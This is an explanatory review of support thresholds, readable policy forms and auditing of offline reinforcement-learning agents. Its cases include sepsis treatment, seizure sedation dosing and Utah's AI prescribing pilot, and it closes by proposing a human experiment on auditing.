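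The federal test is whether a professional can check each piece of advice, while Utah's later stages rely on checking a sample of prescriptions after patients have received them. A short list of drugs makes the sample more informative because it leaves more cases for each drug. It helps much less when a doctor reviews one prescription, because the doctor may know that the AI had only 10 options but not why it chose azelaic acid. Nolla's fixed treatment plans could provide the reason if the system displayed the steps it followed, such as "adult, mild acne, not pregnant". The doctor could check the age and pregnancy status against the patient's answers, but would have to look at the patient's skin to check whether the acne was mild.

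## What the cases show together about simplicity, auditing and cost

Utah's list of acne drugs and the set of motor forces that a robot's neural network permits both limit an agent, but people can read only the list. The table compares all eight cases, and every medical gain in it is an estimate from old records.

| Case | What designers restricted | How they judged support | What happens outside the limit | Form of the policy | Evidence on legibility | Performance |
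|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control and games | Actions unlike recorded ones | Usually a neural network's model of past behaviour | Ban or penalty | Neural networks | None | Pure copying scored 39 points below OSC on movement tasks |
| Sepsis (AI Clinician, OVISS) | AI Clinician: rare transitions; OVISS: one yes-or-no choice | AI Clinician: 5 cases; OVISS: no count | AI Clinician ignores the transition | 750-row table; learned yes-or-no rule | Rankings of influential measurements | Large estimated gains, both disputed |
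| Low blood pressure | Treatments in decision regions | 20 similar neighbours | Existing practice continues | 19-row table | Doctors' comments on charts | Estimated score rose from −0.67 to between −0.48 and −0.30 |
| Count rules (SPIBB, DPRL) | Changes to existing practice | Count of past cases | SPIBB keeps the old probability; DPRL defers | 360 trees for ECMO; search of stored cases for DPRL | None | ECMO rule kept 31% of the unrestricted learner's estimated advantage over imitation |
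| Arthritis and sepsis | Treatments, to the k most common | Rank within a group of patients | No recommendation of that treatment | Decision trees | None | Small estimated gains; larger ones were almost untestable |
| R-LLMC | Doses, to eight draws from a language model | The model's probabilities | Rare doses stay possible | Language model and value networks | Rationales compared with charts, without clinicians | Estimated gain of 0.214 in Boston; no clear gain in Beijing |
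| Recommender systems | Items the old system never showed | Probability under the logging policy | Ban, cap or assumed reward | Ranking models | None | A ban did worse than a cap |
| Prescribing in Utah | Drugs, to an approved list | Human judgement of guidelines, risk and popularity | A doctor decides | AI choosing from a fixed list | Only agreement with physicians | No comparison with an unrestricted system |

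The kind of limit does not determine the form of the policy. A person could read the whole policy in only two cases, low blood pressure and arthritis, and in both the designers chose the readable form separately from the limit. DPRL counts neighbours much as the 19-row policy does, but nobody could print the continuous version of DPRL as a short table. There is little evidence about legibility in any of these cases. Doctors criticised the low-blood-pressure charts, but no study in the table measured whether people could predict what a restricted policy would do.

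Researchers directly measured how much restricting an agent reduced its performance only where they could run the policies or already knew the right answers, as in simulated control and some tests of recommender methods. In those cases, the loss depended largely on whether the recorded data contained good actions. In medicine, the loss is the difference between two estimates, and the estimate for the less restricted policy is usually based on fewer patients whose treatment matched it, so an apparent loss may not be real.

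### Counting the possible policies

The number of policies a design allows is a rough measure of its simplicity. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so b bits can identify one policy among 2ᵇ. With 19 regions and at most four actions in each, a design allows at most 4¹⁹ = 2³⁸ policies, or about 275 billion, so 38 bits are enough to specify one.

| Design | Bits needed to specify a policy |
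|---|---|
| 4 actions in each of 102,844 separate hours | 205,688 |
| 2 actions in each of 102,844 separate hours | 102,844 |
| 25 dose pairs in each of 750 states (AI Clinician) | about 3,483 |
| 4 actions in each of 19 regions | 38 |
| 2 actions in each of 19 regions | 19 |

Grouping the hours can shorten a policy far more than limiting the actions can. Cutting the actions from four to two halves the number of bits needed to describe the policy, while grouping the hours into 19 regions divides it by more than 5,000. The bit counts for separate hours are upper limits, because a policy that treats similar hours alike needs fewer bits.

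The 38 bits also leave out the region boundaries, which a doctor needs to find the right row. If the boundaries were written as a decision tree with 19 end points, the tree would have 18 questions. Each question takes about 4.3 bits to choose one of 20 measurements and 8 bits to choose one of 256 cut-offs, so the questions need about 222 bits in total. The shape of the tree needs another 29, so the boundaries would take six or seven times as many bits as the treatments.

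The real boundaries are probably harder to describe, because Zhang and colleagues find decision points by comparing each hour with past hours under a learned measure of similarity. Storing 20 readings for each of the 102,844 training hours, at 8 bits per reading, takes about 16 million bits. The researchers also say that anyone applying the method to a new medical problem would have to retune its steps, so the boundaries could change along with the recommendations.

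Bits measure length, which is only part of what makes a policy hard to follow. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) separate the effort of working out one decision from the effort of reading the whole policy. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 end points is tedious to read in full, but a person needs to answer only 10 questions to get a recommendation. A doctor at the bedside cares mostly about those 10 questions, while an auditor who must approve the policy may have to read the whole tree.

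### Complicated policies with two actions, simple ones with many doses

Suppose there are 1,000 groups of patients, and each group's records contain 500 cases of treatment A and 500 of treatment B. Both treatments pass any reasonable support threshold in every group. A policy that picks one treatment for each group can do so in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these policies has a description shorter than 990 bits. Describing nearly any of them therefore takes about as much space as listing 1,000 separate choices.

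A learner could easily end up with one of these irregular policies. If A and B work equally well, chance decides which has the higher average in each group, so the policy resembles the results of 1,000 coin tosses. Each recommendation would have 500 precedents, but nobody could summarise the pattern.

Many different doses can also follow one short formula. Parikh, Lanners and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes*, studied 995 critically ill patients with seizures or similar brain activity. They described how doctors give the sedative propofol with a sum of seven terms:

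dose = a₁[1h > 25%] + a₂[1h > 50%] + a₃[1h > 75%] + a₄[6h > 25%] + a₅[6h > 50%] + a₆[1h > 25% and 6h > 25%] + a₇[6h > 25% and 12h > 25%]

Here 1h, 6h and 12h are the average levels of abnormal activity over the past 1, 6 and 12 hours. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. Suppose a₁ is 1, a₂ and a₄ are 0.5, and the rest are zero. Then a patient with an average of 60% over the past hour and 30% over the past six hours gets 2 mg per kilogram per hour. That is 120 mg an hour for someone who weighs 60 kg and 160 mg an hour for someone who weighs 80 kg, so the seven numbers can produce a different dose for each body weight.

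This method's formula is short because the researchers took its form from hospital protocols, not because the agent is restricted. A later step restricts the agent by finding similar patients and blending the formulas that fit their doctors' choices, with weights that add up to 1. Blending keeps the result within the range of past practice, but it can produce a value no doctor has tried. If half the doctors used a value of 0 for a₁ and the other half used 4, a blend could recommend 2. Each patient also gets a separate set of seven numbers, so a doctor can follow one patient's rule more easily than an auditor can review all 995.

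### Six tests that can disagree

An auditor needs to know more than whether a policy is short. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) splits auditability into six tests and applies them to small neural networks. The table gives results for a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The maximum score is 500.

| Test | What it checks | Result |
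|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed; the checker caught a deliberate change to one record |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log restores the original | Passed, though the files were 8.4% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | How often a rule applies in new runs | 48% of steps for one agent's rules, on average |
| Behavioural agreement | Whether two agents choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% |
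| Composition quality | How well a policy built from several agents' rules performs | Scored 206, while four of the eight agents scored 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of future reward are usable | Failed; a policy built on them scored 9 |

Liu derived the rules using a kind of support threshold. He divided each of four readings into four bands, giving 256 possible cells. A cell produced a rule if the agent had taken the same action there at least 8 times and in at least 70% of cases. Although the task has only two actions, each agent's behaviour produced between 100 and 145 rules.

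Two of the agents had rules that shared 77 cells and gave the same action in every one. But on 10,000 new states, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give. This may be partly because a cell covers many different states, so two agents with the same usual action in a cell can still differ in most of its states. The rules also summarise what the agents did during training, while the comparison used the finished agents.

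This result is small, since Liu trained eight agents on each of two toy tasks and the 51.4% comes from a single pair on one task. One agent in that pair reached the maximum score and the other was the worst of the eight. That makes the finding more worrying for an auditor, because comparing their rules made a good agent and a bad one look alike. An auditor who checks only that a policy's actions have support could miss the same kind of difference. Comparing what both policies do on a set of new cases is safer.

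Liu also made agents obey their own rules during training. Wherever a rule applied, a mask blocked every action except the rule's, and the program rebuilt the rules every 50 runs from the agent's growing record. On the pole task, the mask helped three agents and hurt five, including all four that reached the maximum score without it. The average score fell from 327 to 272. On the other task, every agent got the lowest possible score with or without the mask.

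On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the mask had forced, so the rules had generated most of their own evidence. No agent dropped a rule. Training on a fixed record avoids this feedback loop, but a hospital could recreate it by adding cases in which doctors followed the agent's advice. Designers could count those cases separately, so that an action could not pass the threshold just because the agent kept recommending it.

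### Extracting a rule from an unrestricted policy

Rule extraction doesn't restrict the agent's actions, but trains a small, readable policy to imitate the agent. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies from neural networks. The small policies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. No type of policy was best on every task, since small neural networks tended to do better on the simple tasks and decision trees on the Atari games.

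One of the extracted policies drives a car up a hill. It gives each of three actions a score based on the car's position and speed, then takes the action with the highest score. The formula for the first score is

0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575

A person could work out the car's next move by hand from nine such numbers. This makes the agent easier to understand more directly than a support threshold would, because a threshold would leave the original network in place.

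Extraction is less useful if the network still makes the decisions, because the auditor is then reading an approximation. If an extracted tree matches the network in 95% of decisions, and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 40% chance of matching all 18 decisions that the AI Clinician makes in 72 hours. Its mistakes may also be concentrated in rare situations, which have little effect on average accuracy but may matter most to a patient.

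The copying methods that worked best on the simple tasks and the robots are also hard to use in hospitals. They let the small policy act, then record which actions the network would have chosen in the situations that follow. This is easy in a simulator, but a hospital cannot let a half-trained tree choose patients' treatments. It could instead train the tree on recorded situations, but that simpler method did worse in those experiments.

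The inputs need to be readable too. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses images from Atari games into 16 numbers before fitting decision trees and other simple models. A question about one of those numbers is short, but the reader must first find out what the number represents, which isn't necessary with inputs like blood pressure and lactate.

Extracting a rule from a learned policy helps an auditor most when the measurements have familiar meanings and the rule will replace the policy. The auditor can then use the rule to answer general questions, such as which patients will receive a drug. Extraction does not provide evidence for the rule's recommendations.

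### Explaining a choice by past cases

An auditor investigating one disputed decision may learn more from similar cases than from a general rule. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that bases each choice on a few recorded examples. For each possible action, it looks for a weighted mix of past cases that resembles the current situation and that action. It then predicts the outcome by applying the same weights to the outcomes of those cases. If three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and outcome scores of 80, 60 and 70, the predicted score is 72.

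This method needed its own restriction. The controller considers 100 random actions and normally keeps the half that past cases match best. On a simulated pendulum, where higher scores are better, it scored −1.25 with this filter. The score fell to −503 when it kept 90% of the actions, and to −853 without any filter. The controller could find the nearest past cases for every action, but for many actions those cases were not close enough to predict the result.

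The filter is also relative, so it keeps 50 of the 100 actions even if none has a close match, much as BCQ's relative threshold always allows the most common action. An auditor would therefore want to see how well the examples match, not only that the controller found some. The controller also measures similarity in an encoding learned by a neural network, which a doctor could not easily check.

Past cases are most helpful when an auditor can open the files and the explanation includes the alternatives. Sun and colleagues give the example of allocating a ventilator, which should involve comparing the likely results of using it and not using it. A list of patients who did well on a ventilator would leave out the likely results of not using one. Even with lists for both options, the auditor would understand one decision but might be unable to predict the next, which could rest on entirely different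 cases.

Of the three methods, only a hard restriction can support a promise that an agent will never choose an action below a certain level of evidence. An auditor might reasonably want all three: a restriction to limit what the agent may do, a readable extracted rule for its general behaviour, and examples from past cases for decisions that someone disputes.

### Why a common action may still be a bad one

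A large number of cases shows precisely what happened to the people who received a treatment, but not what would have happened to them without it. A treatment can appear in thousands of records because doctors share a bad habit, choose it mainly for their sickest patients, or continue using it after a better one appears.

Suppose 20,000 patients have the same disease, and half receive a drug. The percentages in the table are death rates.

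| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 8,000 patients, 40% | 2,000 patients, 50% |
| Mild illness | 2,000 patients, 5% | 8,000 patients, 10% |
| All patients | 10,000 patients, 33% | 10,000 patients, 18% |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet overall, patients who receive it die almost twice as often as those who don't. Chance could explain only about 1 percentage point of the 15-point difference, and both choices easily pass a support threshold of 20 cases.

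People usually reply that dense data at least make such errors possible to find. In this example, an auditor who knows how ill each patient was can compare the two columns within each row and see that the drug helps. If the severe group had only three untreated patients, the comparison would be useless.

Medical records provide some support for this reply. *Explaining by Imitating* used records of 1,737 people in an Alzheimer's study to model how doctors' beliefs changed from visit to visit and when they ordered brain scans. In 6.5% of patients, a late scan immediately made doctors nearly certain that the patient was deteriorating, which suggests that they could have diagnosed the patient earlier. The analysis also suggested that 19% of scans were unnecessary, because no likely result would have changed the doctors' beliefs much.

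Parikh and colleagues also looked for mistakes in a common practice. They report that doctors often prescribe too much anti-seizure medicine because no evidence-based guidelines exist for these patients. Similar patients received different doses, which let the researchers estimate that people with mild activity would do better on less medicine. Overall, they estimated that better dosing would reduce the share of poor outcomes by 23.6 percentage points.

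The reply fails if all doctors share the habit. The Alzheimer's analysis evaluates a late scan partly by comparing it with what doctors typically do, so a delay common to all of them would look normal. A support threshold can preserve such a habit by excluding a rare treatment that might work better than the common one.

It also fails if the records omit the reason for a choice. Without the severity of illness, the table above would contain only its last row, and more data would not reveal the mistake. The estimate by Parikh and colleagues assumes that no hidden factor affects both the abnormal brain activity and the outcome, which they acknowledge they cannot test. A reduction of 23.6 points is so large that a hidden difference between patients is a serious possibility. Their method also assumes that doctors' choices are already close to the best policy, so it is better at adjusting doses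 than at discovering that the whole approach is wrong.

Outdated practice is easier to detect if the records include dates and some doctors switched treatments before others. An auditor can then compare old and new treatments given in the same year. If every doctor switched at once, the auditor would have to compare different years, when staff, equipment and other treatments may also have changed. A drug introduced last month may have almost no records to compare.

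How often an action appears in the data can also influence an agent, even when the repeats add no information. In a maze with two routes to the goal, Sun and colleagues copied the recordings that began one of the routes up to four times, and their controller then chose that route more often. This did no harm because both routes worked. In medicine, the same effect could make an agent prefer a treatment just because a large hospital used it often.

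Restriction can also gradually weaken the reply, because doctors who follow the agent will give fewer patients the alternatives. A hospital would need to keep some variation in treatment, ideally through randomised trials, to check the agent later.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have compared people's audits of restricted and unrestricted policies. The claim that restriction makes auditing easier therefore rests on arguments about shorter lists of actions, available precedents and better estimates.

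The human study by Qian and colleagues comes closest in design. Participants receive an extracted policy and predict which action it would take in selected game situations. They also watch pairs of clips, one of the original policy playing and one of the extracted policy, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. But neither policy has a support threshold, and a trust rating does not show whether someone could find a fault.

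In *Explaining by Imitating*, nine clinicians compared ways of presenting decisions. All nine preferred a picture of the doctor's changing beliefs to a plain history of tests and results, and seven preferred a map of decision boundaries to a description of the goals behind the decisions. The survey did not test whether the preferred versions helped them catch mistakes, so these preferences alone don't show that the versions make auditing easier.

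A direct experiment could train four policies on the same records, using a neural network and a decision tree, each with and without a support threshold. Doctors would predict each policy's choices for new patients and look for faults that the researchers had planted. This design would separate the effect of the threshold from that of a readable form. To distinguish a 50% rate of finding faults from a 65% rate, the researchers would need about 170 independent judgements per policy, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

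A threshold removes untried doses, so if the researchers planted only those faults, the auditors of a restricted policy would have nothing to find. The researchers would also have to plant common treatments given to the wrong patients, because a restricted policy can still make those mistakes.
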